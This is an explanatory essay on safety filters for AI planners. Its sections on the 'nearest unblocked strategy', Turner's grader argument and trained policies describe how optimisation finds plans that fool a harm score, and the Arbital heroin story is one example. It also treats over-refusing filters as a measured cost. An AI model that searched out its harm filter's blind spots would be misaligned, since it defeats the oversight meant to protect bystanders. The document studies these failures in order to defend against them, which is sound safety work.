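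Cosine similarity to an anchor can work as a safety filter, provided that engineers first train the embedding on true measurements of what matters. Here they used the positions of objects, and 300 labelled recordings were enough for the real arm. For text about harm, nobody can measure how far blocking a fire exit is from poisoning someone and train an encoder to match that distance, although people's ratings might serve as a rough substitute. The success is also limited to failure images like those the world model saw in training.

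### When the predicted future leaves out the failure

A filter that scores predictions can be no better than those predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car and two forbidden areas, one of which no car had entered in the training data. When they had the world model predict a drive into that area, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the next predicted image. Scoring a future by its worst moment doesn't help here, because the prediction leaves out the failure, just as the warehouse robot's description left out the fire exit.

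A situation unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. Testing whether the predicted state looks unusual is a poor way to detect one, because the car's new position looks normal even though the step from the old state to the new one is unusual. Seo and colleagues compared several measures on a car whose training data contained no failures. A filter that relied on how common the predicted state was in the training data was right 77 percent of the time, averaged over safe and unsafe states. Measures that took the current state and the action into account mostly reached 92 to 94 percent.

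A check for unusual text would probably have the same weakness as a check for unusual states, because "Put the device at bed 4 into standby" is an ordinary sentence.

Their preferred measure uses an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random settings and learn the same task. Each network predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread. Where there is plenty of data the networks tend to agree, and where there is little they tend to differ. The uncertainty u is

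u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The second term removes the randomness that every network expects, such as sensor noise, and leaves the disagreement between them.

With two networks and a single number to predict, the formula they use becomes simple. If the two means are a distance D apart and both networks expect a standard deviation of σ, then

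u = ln(2 / (1 + exp(−D²/(4σ²))))

Two identical predictions give u = 0, however large σ is. If the means are 0.4 apart and σ is 0.1, u is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. If σ is 0.4 instead, u is only 0.12, because the gap is no larger than the noise both networks predict. The real system had five networks for the robot arm and ten for the car, and its latent states contained hundreds of numbers or more.

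Seo and colleagues then enlarged the failure region. They replaced the classifier's rating ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a limit that they set with familiar data held back from training. The rating is now negative if the state is a known failure or if the networks disagree by more than ε. When the predicted car jumps out of the forbidden area, the disagreement about the jump makes the rating negative, and because the safety value keeps the worst moment, the harmless-looking state that follows can't undo it.

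In the test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the share of runs that ended in failure. One task policy had learned from rewards and the other from imitating 200 safe demonstrations. The harder version of the task varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks.

| Blocks | Task policy | No filter | Known failures only | Uncertainty added |
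|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Standard | Imitation | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Harder | Reward | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Harder | Imitation | 58% | 62% | 31% |

With the imitating policy, the filter for known failures was worse than no filter. When a filter blocks an action, it puts the backup policy in control, and this backup policy had learned inside a faulty world model. In the harder version, Seo and colleagues saw the filter detect the danger too late and then make abrupt movements that dropped the block.

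The cautious filter overrode far more actions than the other filter. On standard blocks with the reward-trained policy, it stepped in 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the other. Under the cautious filter, 8 percent of runs with that policy ended without success or failure, compared with 28 percent with the imitating policy. Safe successes still rose in all four rows, from 17 to 38 percent in the hardest.

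The difference was greatest on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a wooden tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82 percent of replays with the filter for known failures, even though that filter had a stricter threshold, and in 8 percent with the filter that also accounted for uncertainty.

Disagreement between the networks is still only a proxy for danger. Seo and colleagues point out that predictions can also be wrong in familiar surroundings, and that networks trained separately from the world model may not reflect its real uncertainty. If all five networks were trained on data with no examples of a fire exit in use, they might well all predict that blocking the door changes nothing.

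### What it costs to refuse

A filter can avoid every failure by rejecting every action, so its failure rate means little without the number of safe actions it rejects. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, counted these rejections in a task where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. The robot's motion sensors give the ball's position and speed, but a block placed at random each time appears only in the camera image. An action is a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

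One study compared three vectors that a filter could use. The first is the world model's own latent state. The second is the latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels. The third is the output of a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels and used alongside the unchanged world model.

To measure how well each vector separates safe actions from hazards, the researchers sorted the logged actions into groups with similar vectors and similar pushes. Suppose one group contains 90 safe actions and 10 hazards. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse all 100 actions to block the 10 hazards. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall into groups containing at least one hazard. It is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no logged hazard.

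A trained classifier can do better because it can make different decisions within a group. Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each vector and used conformal calibration to set its threshold so that it accepted about 2 percent of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other.

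| Measure | World model's own vector | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The world model's own vector contained almost no information about the block. The block was in the picture, but the encoder had learned to predict the next latent state and could do that without it. The filter therefore treated both scenes in every pair the same way, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. It still accepted only about 2 percent of hazards overall, because most hazards involve the walls. A user who looked only at that figure would not know that the filter could not detect blocks. A low average miss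 rate can similarly hide the fact that a harm filter never catches a blocked exit.

Refusals can also keep the planner from reaching its goals. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 percent with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, and the collisions fell to 6 and 1 percent. The other two filters prevented most collisions too, but largely by stopping the planner, which reached neither a goal nor an obstacle in over 60 percent of episodes.

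An engineer whose robot stops this often will want to loosen the filter. At a threshold that accepts 20 percent of hazards, all three versions refuse only about 4 percent of safe actions, and the better encoder no longer has an advantage.

These results come from one maze and one world model, with 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable. The separate encoder also used a different classifier in the planner runs than it did for its other results. More importantly, the calibration covers random pushes like those in the logged data, but not the actions a planner proposes, which are the ones a filter has to screen in use. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

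### Agents that choose their actions as text

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) introduced 25 text adventure games with labels for the morality of the player's actions. This setting is closer to a text harm score, because the actions are typed commands. A language model with some knowledge of ethics steered CALM, which was one of the best agents for such games at the time. The steered agent behaved more morally and performed no worse in the games.

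The learned score steered the agent, but the labels graded it, so immoral actions that the score failed to flag still counted as failures. The agent's improvement under the labels is good evidence that a score learned from text can contain real information about harm and remain informative under some optimisation. However, the 2021 agent was a weak optimiser, and both the language models that would supply the score and the agents that would act on it have changed greatly since then.

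A result from image repair is less encouraging, but also less closely related to the subject. The planner in *Look Before You Restore* (2026) chooses which operations to apply to a damaged picture. A learned model predicts how much each operation will help and the probabilities of harm and severe harm, where "harm" apparently means making the picture worse. One version of the planner applied the penalty V − k·s with two harm scores, subtracting these probabilities from each operation's score with weights of 0.75 and 2.

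That version produced the most faithful pictures on average of all the variants that used the world model, but it also had the highest rate of harm, at 18.8 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for a version that looked two steps ahead. The gap is small, and it could come from poor predictions as easily as from the planner favouring operations whose harm the model underestimates. Either way, subtracting a learned estimate of harm did not reduce harm here, and *Look Before You Restore* leaves the penalties out of its main experiments.

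### Was the score optimised against, or only inaccurate?

A harm score is merely inaccurate if it misjudges an action regardless of how the action was proposed. It has been optimised against if its errors are more common among the actions a search favours than among similar unselected actions. The two problems often occur together, since a search can only exploit errors that exist. Better data might fix an inaccurate score, but if the score is being optimised against, the search may also need to be limited.

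The example of the M&M's bags is a case of inaccuracy. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a fixed recording of an unsafe movement, so nothing was searching for a movement that the filter would miss. The filter's failure to distinguish the scene pairs in the maze is an even clearer case, because no search was used to choose the pushes.

The block-pulling results are harder to interpret. The task policies had not trained against the filter, but the backup policy effectively had. It is trained by searching for actions with a high safety value, so if the world model wrongly predicts that some action leads to safety, the search will tend to find that action. This would explain why the filter for known failures sometimes did more damage than no filter, and why treating uncertain predictions as failures helped.

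A lack of data would also explain much of it. With the simulated car, Seo and colleagues added different numbers of random drives to 1,000 careful ones, in which the car never reached a position where failure was unavoidable. With 50 random drives, the filter for known failures was right 84 percent of the time, averaged over safe and unsafe states, and the filter with uncertainty was right 93 percent of the time. With 500, both reached 97 percent. But more data also leaves a search fewer errors to exploit, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Running the backup policy and random actions from the same starting states, then comparing the predicted safety with what happened, would help. If the predictions were too optimistic only for the backup policy's actions, the search would be the cause.

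An experiment that isolates the effect of search has to keep the score fixed and change only the amount of searching. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) comes closest. It tests planners that search a latent world model for action sequences that reach a goal. A plan's predicted cost is its predicted final distance from the goal, and a simulator gives the true cost. The main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples new sequences around those. It runs for 30 rounds, which gives 9,000 candidates in all.

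A longer search sometimes ended in what the paper calls an adversarial plan, one that scores well under the world model but fails in the simulator. The most informative cases are problems the planner had solved in an earlier round before further search replaced the working plan with a failing one. The world model had the same errors in every round, so inaccuracy alone can't explain the failure; the planner also had to search long enough to reach an error.

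On those problems, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* also tested whether any score could distinguish final plans that failed from those that succeeded. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The predicted cost reached 0.51 in a two-room navigation task and 0.55 in a task where an arm moves a cube. The best score for detecting out-of-distribution predictions reached 0.56 and 0.63 on the same tasks.

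These figures look discouraging beside the large gains Seo and colleagues got from uncertainty, but they come from a different kind of test. Seo and colleagues built uncertainty into the training of the safety value, so the backup policy learned to avoid uncertain actions. The later test measured whether a score can be used to identify a bad plan once the search has finished. It also involved a cost for missing a goal rather than a harm score, which could behave differently.

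The labels in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* would permit a similar comparison for text agents. An experiment could train one agent with the moral score and another without it, apply the same filter to both afterwards, and measure what share of each agent's approved actions are immoral. If that share were larger for the agent trained with the score, that agent would have learned where the score goes wrong. The second agent is needed because the games may reward immoral behaviour, in which case an agent that ignores the score would also pick immoral actions that happen to pass. It would therefore not be enough to find that one agent's approved actions are immoral more often than other actions with the same score.

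## Must a planner act as an adversary to its own harm score?

In the navigation and cube-moving tasks, further search sometimes replaced a working plan with one that scored well but failed, although nobody had given the planner the goal of exploiting errors in its world model. Some researchers think this normally results from choosing the highest-rated plan. If they are right, such a planner acts as an adversary to its own harm score whatever its purpose. Others blame particular designs and think better ones would avoid the problem.

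### The nearest plan that still passes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made an early argument for the first view in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose a planner rates plan X highest, and engineers add a rule or penalty that excludes X. The planner may well choose next the plan most similar to X that the rule or penalty doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that X probably came up because it served the planner's goal well. Plans that closely resemble X are likely to serve that goal well too, and may be just as dangerous.

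Arbital describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. When it becomes able to plan on giving them heroin, its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for doing so. It then plans to use cocaine, and after they ban every listed drug, it plans research on a new one. After further bans, it considers a separate machine that administers the heroin, then paying people to do it, then an advertising campaign for voluntary use. The last ban seems to work until the system can alter brains to produce opiates themselves.

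The argument depends on three conditions, and a warehouse robot with a harm filter meets them all. First, the planner must search for any plan that satisfies some criterion, so that when one plan is blocked, it finds another that satisfies the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for engineers to list every alternative. In the abstract game of tic-tac-toe, they could check that none of the other squares is equivalent to the centre, but nobody can do this for plans in a warehouse. Third, the engineers must lack an exact test for what they want. Chess programs don't need endless patching because they have an exact test for checkmate.

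Arbital also explains why a single word can be hard to turn into a rule. The set of "poisonous" molecules, for example, has an extremely irregular boundary. A filter with one harm anchor blocks every embedding within a fixed angle of it, so the filter's boundary is the high-dimensional version of a circle. The boundary of actual harm is unlikely to have that shape, and where the two boundaries differ, some harmful plans will pass.

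But the nearest unblocked plan isn't always harmful. In the heroin story, the goal rewards the effect that people object to, so every substitute preserves it. The warehouse planner's goal instead rewards speed. If the filter blocks throwing boxes onto the walkway, the next fastest plan might be to slide them along an empty aisle, which could be safe. The danger depends on how many of the fast plans save time by skipping a precaution.

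In comments on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with the argument but drew a different lesson. He thought any system that maximises an explicit goal with ad hoc exceptions was unworkable for many reasons, and expected reasonable people to build something else. The person who replied suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems would maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano may have been too optimistic about what people would build. Wachi and colleagues studied a method that chooses the highest-ranked answer that passes a safety filter, which is a small version of the design he dismissed.

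### Searching for the evaluator's errors

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues more broadly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that robust grading is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". A grader is any procedure that rates plans, and it is robust if a search can't find plans with ratings they don't deserve. Turner objects to designs in which the grader's output is the main or only thing the system maximises.

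He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Both study at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. The second child notices and spends less time on his books and more time near the gym. If he became far more intelligent, he might find some meaningless gesture that gets a rating in the millions because of how her brain works. This child has no ill will towards his mother and is doing what she made him care about.

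Turner connects this with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of many estimates to be too high. He accepts that the curse varies in severity. A person who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but this is unlikely to be disastrous. The curse is strongest in a search through every possible plan. Such a search also wastes computation, because one part of the system looks for plans that fool the grader while another part tries to keep the grader from being fooled.

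Turner's critics answered that a grader can contain errors and still be good enough, provided the planner can't find or exploit them. Selecting for errors doesn't always lead to bad results either. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful, which implies that it sometimes isn't. In the model with independent, normally distributed errors, the selected plan's error grew with the search budget, but so did its true value. Turner's argument therefore shows that a maximiser will favour overrated plans, but how much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed.

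His definition also separates the two ways of using a harm score. Under a strong penalty, the score can become the main quantity the planner maximises, as it did at k = 1,000, when chance variation in the score accounted for nearly all of the winning plan's lead. This closely resembles the second child's situation. Under a threshold, the planner searches for speed, not for errors in the score, so Yudkowsky's argument fits this case better than Turner's does.

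### Plans drawn from ordinary behaviour

Most real planners don't examine every possible plan. In the online discussion of Turner's ideas, one participant compared two ways of using a face classifier that is easy to fool. The first is to search all possible images for the highest score, which would probably turn up a strange pattern with no face in it. The second is to score only 10,000 images from a generative model, which produces new images like those it was trained on. The participant bet that the five highest-scoring images would still show faces, because the model hardly ever produces the strange patterns.

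The bet seems good, but one of the suggested generators is a model trained on photographs of faces. All 10,000 of its images would show faces, so choosing one at random would work equally well. The example shows that a good generator can make a bad score harmless. A planner would get the same protection only from a generator whose plans were already nearly all harmless.

A reply in the same discussion measured the search in bits, where each bit doubles the number of candidates. Choosing from 10,000 takes about 13 bits. If fooling the score takes 20 bits, about one plan in a million will fool it, and a single search of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. A robot that runs such a search for each of 100 jobs has a 61 percent chance of finding at least one. A search limit that looks safe for one decision may therefore be too loose when the robot makes many.

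The formula 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the share of proposals that are harmful and pass the filter, also gives the risk for a planner that draws only a few candidates from a generator. As before, the figures hold only if the harmful plans that pass the filter are always the fastest.

| Share of proposals that are harmful and pass | 5 proposals | 50 proposals | 500 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 9.6% | 64% | over 99.9% |
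| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The top row may be realistic for fire exits. People leave boxes in front of them, usually from haste, and a model that imitates human plans will also imitate human oversights. Drawing plans from ordinary behaviour should protect a harm score against gibberish and bizarre wordings, the equivalent of the strange patterns, but it does much less against ordinary plans whose descriptions leave out the danger, such as "Stack the boxes in the free space by the rear door."

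The generator also has to stay the same. The participant who replied expected that a generator rewarded for high scores would start producing images that fool the classifier. The same could happen if engineers regularly retrain a plan generator on the plans that passed the filter and finished fastest. Harmful shortcuts would then become more common among its proposals, even if the robot never considered more than five plans at a time.

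### An agent that cares about harm itself

Turner proposes building something more like the first child, whose decisions depend on the work itself. In his account, someone who values a thing has many small influences on their decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values sweets might reach for one that comes into view, or plan a trip to the shop when hungry. If one of these influences disappeared, the person would still value sweets. None of the influences has to rate every conceivable plan correctly, because the person isn't searching for the plan that triggers them most strongly.

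A warehouse robot with such values might keep passages clear, slow down near people and look behind an unfamiliar door before blocking it. It could still consult a harm score, but only as evidence about harm. It would have no reason to look for plans that fool the score, since fooling the score wouldn't prevent harm. Turner adds that an agent that can predict where its thinking will lead would avoid searches likely to mislead it. If it foresaw that searching a million plans would mostly turn up errors, it would search less widely or check the chosen plan another way.

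Critics asked how the agent would get these values. Its trainers have to reward some behaviour, and they can misjudge what they reward. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, they may train an agent to value pictures. A mother who tries to teach her son to work hard could instead teach him to value difficulty, so that he signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall. In the warehouse, trainers who reward every run in which nobody gets hurt will reward many runs in which the robot blocks an exit, because fires are rare.

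The critics also argued that Turner had hidden the conflict. A robot would consider a clever plan good if it was harmless under the robot's own concept of harm, but its makers, whose concept is slightly different, would see the same plan as an exploit. One critic imagined a diamond-making AI that discovers a cheaper process that leaves a few more impurities. To decide whether to use it, the AI has to ask how impure a diamond can be, and its wish for efficiency pushes it toward a looser concept of diamond, just as a search pushes toward plans that exploit a grader's errors.

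Turner's strongest reply is that trainers only need to judge the situations that arise in training, until the agent is capable enough to protect its own values, whereas a robust grader has to be right about every plan a search could reach. With 10,000 training runs and 10^16 possible ten-step plans, there are a trillion plans for every run. But the reply relies on the agent extending what it learned to new situations as its trainers intended, which the critics doubt.

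In his sketch of how such an agent might plan, the agent starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts the first one it predicts will produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. A critic asked why this doesn't count as maximising a grader's output. Although each round generates only five candidates, 200 rounds generate 1,000, and each round builds on the last. The outcome then depends on whether the agent notices when its predictions have become unreliable.

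A defender of Turner's position and a critic reached partial agreement after a long exchange. The defender still found agents with their own values more promising, but agreed that this wasn't obvious. The critic preferred graders for jobs in which people don't yet know exactly what they want. Both argued from thought experiments, so their agreement is only weak evidence about real planners.

### Many weak constraints

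Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a concept would have no exploitable edge cases if a system represented it by a very large number of weak connections to other concepts. Such a system would recognise psychological manipulation as a form of force even if nobody had mentioned it, because manipulation involves deliberate deception and deception is connected with harm. A plan could fit a few of these connections by accident, but thousands of others would count against it. Loosemore conceded that nobody could prove such a system reliable, and relied instead on the observation that networks of this kind work much better in practice than theory would lead us to expect.

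This argument requires the constraints to fail independently, and the person he was debating doubted that they would. Suppose a harm score is the average of 10,000 small judgements, each with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of

0.1/√10,000 = 0.001

A search through 10,000 candidates would find an error of only about 0.004, far too small to matter, so under this assumption Loosemore is right. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation becomes

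0.1 × √(0.1 + 0.9/10,000) = 0.032

and the same search finds an error of about 0.12, enough to take a harmful plan from 0.40 to below the filter's threshold of 0.30. A million judgements would be no better than 10,000, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the error they share.

Missing facts produce the worst kind of shared error. If the description omits that the rear door is a fire exit, every judgement that the words "fire exit" would have affected fails together.

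Adversarial examples show that a search can also push normally independent errors in the same direction. Image classifiers combine many weak features, and someone who can calculate how the output responds to each pixel can change every pixel very slightly so that the effects add up. If all 10,000 judgements are wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, their average is also wrong by 0.1, which is a hundred times the standard deviation of the average when errors are independent. Using many features can therefore make a model more vulnerable to a guided search, even though it reduces the effect of random errors.

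A harm score based on cosine similarity already has roughly the form Loosemore recommends, since it adds up hundreds of small products and its embeddings come from a network with far more connections. Yet embedding models often place a sentence close to its negation. But Loosemore wanted weak constraints to govern the whole system, including its motives, and a harm filter with a threshold is the kind of single decision rule he warned against making everything depend on.

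### Three robots in one warehouse

Suppose a robot has to clear an aisle and searches exhaustively for the fastest plan that passes a harm filter. It compares about 10^16 ten-step plans. Even if only one plan in a trillion were harmful and passed the filter, there would be 10,000 such plans, and the robot would choose one of them if it were the fastest of all the plans that passed. No real planner examines that many plans, but one that keeps improving its best plan can produce some of the same effect. All the selection happens during planning, so engineers can reduce it immediately by lowering the search budget.

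The second robot asks a language model for five plans and picks the fastest that passes. This is weak selection, since the best of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best of 10,000. The robot may still block the fire exit if the model often suggests plans that do so. As one of Turner's critics pointed out, even a planner that considers only two or three plans needs a source for them, and that source doesn't produce them at random. Developers now commonly train language models with rewards for completing tasks, so the five plans may come from a model that already tends to produce shortcuts. If the robot also sends rejected plans back for revision along with their scores, the process becomes a guided search instead of five separate proposals.

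The third robot proposes only one action at a time, using a policy that engineers trained in advance. They commonly reward such a policy for good results and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If p₀(a) is the original probability of action a, V(a) is its reward and T sets the strength of the tie to the original behaviour, then the ideal result of this training is a policy with

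p(a) proportional to p₀(a) × exp(V(a)/T)

Suppose the original policy carries the boxes to the storeroom 99 times in 100 and stacks them by the rear door once, blocking the exit. Both actions pass the filter, and stacking the boxes by the door is 30 minutes faster. If T is 10 minutes, training multiplies the odds of stacking them there by e³, or about 20, and the robot blocks the exit 17 percent of the time. If T is 5 minutes, it blocks the exit 80 percent of the time. The robot never compares plans while working, so limiting its search budget would have no effect.

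In this example, the policy learned to be fast and the filter happened to miss the result. If the reward also includes the penalty −k·s, the policy learns the score's errors directly. With k = 1,000 and T = 10, training makes an action whose wording scores 0.05 too low about 150 times as likely as an equally good action with an accurate score. A threshold can have a similar effect if the filter operates during training, because a blocked action gets no reward and the policy learns which descriptions pass.

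Turner's defenders fairly point out that a policy trained on a score does not necessarily search for high scores. It repeats what earned rewards before, so it has no particular tendency to exploit errors in the score that never came up in training. A critic replied that when training gives the policy detailed feedback from the score, the policy may learn a good deal about where the score is wrong. Long training is also itself a search, done before the robot starts work. An error that occurs once in 10,000 attempts will occur about 100 times in a million, and each time the reward makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

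The same process can make the robot safer if the reward reflects what happened. If inspectors record every blocked exit and the reward falls each time, the policy will learn to leave exits clear, even though the harm score doesn't cover them. But if the score is the only source of information about harm, the policy will learn its errors too. The filter will then rarely block anything, and an engineer who looks only at the number of blocked actions can't tell whether the robot has learned to act safely or just learned what the filter lets through.

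## Which remedies help, and what does each leave open?

The warehouse robot's harm filter can fail because its embeddings mostly reflect a description's topic, because the description leaves out a decisive fact, or because a long search finds one of the rare harmful plans that the filter misses. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Better anchors

Summers Stay suggests moving a concept away from its opposites by replacing the single word with a weighted sum that gives its synonyms positive weights and its antonyms negative weights. WordNet, a database of English words, lists both for many terms. He reports no test of the idea, but a small calculation shows what it should do to a harm anchor.

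Let h and s be vectors of length 1 for "harm" and "safe", and suppose their cosine is 0.7 because the two words appear in similar texts. The new anchor is h − w·s, where w sets how much of "safe" to subtract.

| w | Anchor's cosine with "harm" | Anchor's cosine with "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.39 |

The subtraction removes what the two words have in common, which is roughly the topic of danger. A careful instruction such as "Keep the solvent away from the heater" should no longer score high for its topic alone. But harmful texts score lower too. At w = 1, even a text whose vector is identical to that of "harm" scores only 0.39, so engineers would have to lower the threshold, and chance variation in scores would matter more. Summers Stay expects the concept's vector to remain very close to the word's vector, which suggests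 small weights and a small gain.

Researchers have also tried reshaping the whole vector space to fit verified facts. Summers Stay warns that this can distort relations not covered by those facts. A weighted sum avoids this risk because it leaves every other vector unchanged.

Engineers can also use several anchors, such as one each for fire, poisoning and broken confidentiality, and take the highest cosine as the score. A single anchor can cover only about 11 unrelated kinds of harm at a threshold of 0.30, and using several removes that limit. A planner would then need a description that lies far from all the anchors. More anchors also cause more false alarms. If each of 27 anchors independently blocks 1 percent of harmless plans, the filter blocks 24 percent of them.

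A trained classifier replaces the handmade anchor with labelled examples. If it uses the same embeddings, it may just learn a better direction than the average of the examples. For instance, adding "not" moves a vector in a fairly consistent direction, and a classifier can learn to use that movement, which has little effect on the score from a general harm anchor. Someone has to label the examples, though, and the classifier will have the same gaps they do.

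All three changes leave the fire exit blocked, because no anchor or classifier can recover a fact that the description omits.

### Scoring the predicted result

One remedy is to have the planner submit a command, such as place(box_7, region_3), instead of a sentence. A predictor then predicts how the scene will change, a separate describer puts the change into words, and the filter scores that description. The planner cannot lower a score by rewording a plan, because none of the planner's wording reaches the filter.

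*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) builds something similar into a safety check for household robots. After each approved action, a language model updates a list of objects and their states, and the check uses that list to assess the next action. In one example plan, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table, and later serves coffee in it. Serving the coffee seems harmless without a record of what is in the cup.

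For the warehouse, the predictor would look up region_3 on the robot's map. If the map marks the rear door as a fire exit, the describer can write "the boxes block the fire exit", which gives the filter a description of the harm to score. If the map shows only a door, the harm score stays as low as before.

A correct prediction can also miss the harm. On most days, blocking the exit with boxes hurts nobody, so an accurate prediction would show only boxes by a door. A useful predictor would have to report what the action makes impossible, such as opening the door, or include unlikely events like a fire.

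The method also takes far more computation than calculating a cosine similarity. Checking 10,000 ten-step plans with two language model calls per step would take about 200,000 calls. A planner could check only its few best plans, but it would still tend to select plans that the predictor gets wrong, as in the navigation and cube-moving tasks.

### Training on failures that people find

In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs a classifier gets wrong, and engineers then retrain the classifier on them. Redwood Research made the best-documented early attempt at this for harmful text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts. A classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced or worsened a physical injury, and the system kept generating continuations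 until one passed.

The first classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled examples and used a very strict threshold. It rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this made almost no difference because another continuation was nearly always available. People comparing filtered and unfiltered text preferred the filtered text 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Filtering reduced the rate of injuries from 2.4 percent to about 0.003 percent.

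Paid writers then produced harmful continuations that the classifier accepted, and the researchers added these to the training data in three stages, keeping the total number of examples the same. The table gives the results on 2,447 injurious continuations from ordinary output.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless continuations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 2 | 25.5% |
| Handwritten failures added | 3 | 27.0% |
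| Automatic paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% |
| Failures written with software help added | 2 | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. But when the writers attacked the finished classifiers, they took about twice as long to find a failure in the last one as in the first. Earlier, during data collection, one round of retraining had increased the time per failure from 13 to 22 minutes.

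A miss rate of 2 in 2,447 is about 0.08 percent, though with so few misses the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. About 1 in 50,000 continuations in the test was both injurious and accepted. If such misses always ranked first, a planner with 10,000 candidates would pick one 18 percent of the time, and a planner with 100,000 candidates would pick one 86 percent of the time. The story system avoided this because it took the first continuation that passed and didn't rank them.

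Feedback from the score also made failures much easier to find. In an informal test, one writer used software that showed how changes would affect the score and produced a failure every 20 minutes. Without the software, the writer produced only one failure in three and a half hours. A planner that can read its own harm score has the same advantage and, unlike a person, can search without breaks.

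The benefit of retraining can be temporary. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to reproduce an expert model's judgements, optimised a language model against the proxy, and updated the proxy during training. When the proxy learned only the expert's numerical scores, each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust to over-optimisation. The proxy measured quality, not harm, but the result suggests that a harm classifier might benefit from learning the reasons for a label as well as the label.

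If an inspector reports the blocked fire exit, engineers can add the sentence about the rear door to the training data as a harmful example. The filter will then also block that sentence in warehouses where the rear door leads to a cupboard. The planner may also choose the next fastest place, perhaps in front of an electrical panel, and someone will have to find that failure too.

### Limiting the search

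Quantilization leaves the score unchanged and weakens the planner's selection of actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected value for the task, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

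Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that makes this useful. If D(a) is an action's probability in the trusted distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

because concentrating all the choices on a fraction q of the distribution can multiply a probability by at most 1/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

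expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

If 1 in 10,000 trusted plans is harmful and passes the filter, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most 1 time in 100. This bound holds however large the search is, even if the harmful plans are the fastest.

The price is slower work. Suppose the time that warehouse plans take is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

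| Method | Average time saved | Highest chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random trusted plan (q = 1) | 0 minutes | 0.01% |
| q = 0.1 | 17.5 minutes | 0.1% |
| q = 0.01 | 26.7 minutes | 1% |
| q = 0.001 | 33.7 minutes | 10% |
| Fastest of 10,000 plans | 38.5 minutes | 63% |

Using q = 0.01 saves about 12 fewer minutes per job than the full search. Taking the fastest of only 100 plans would have nearly the same limit on risk and save 25.1 minutes, so a small search budget achieves most of what quantilization does. The main advantage of a quantilizer is that a faster computer doesn't make it more dangerous.

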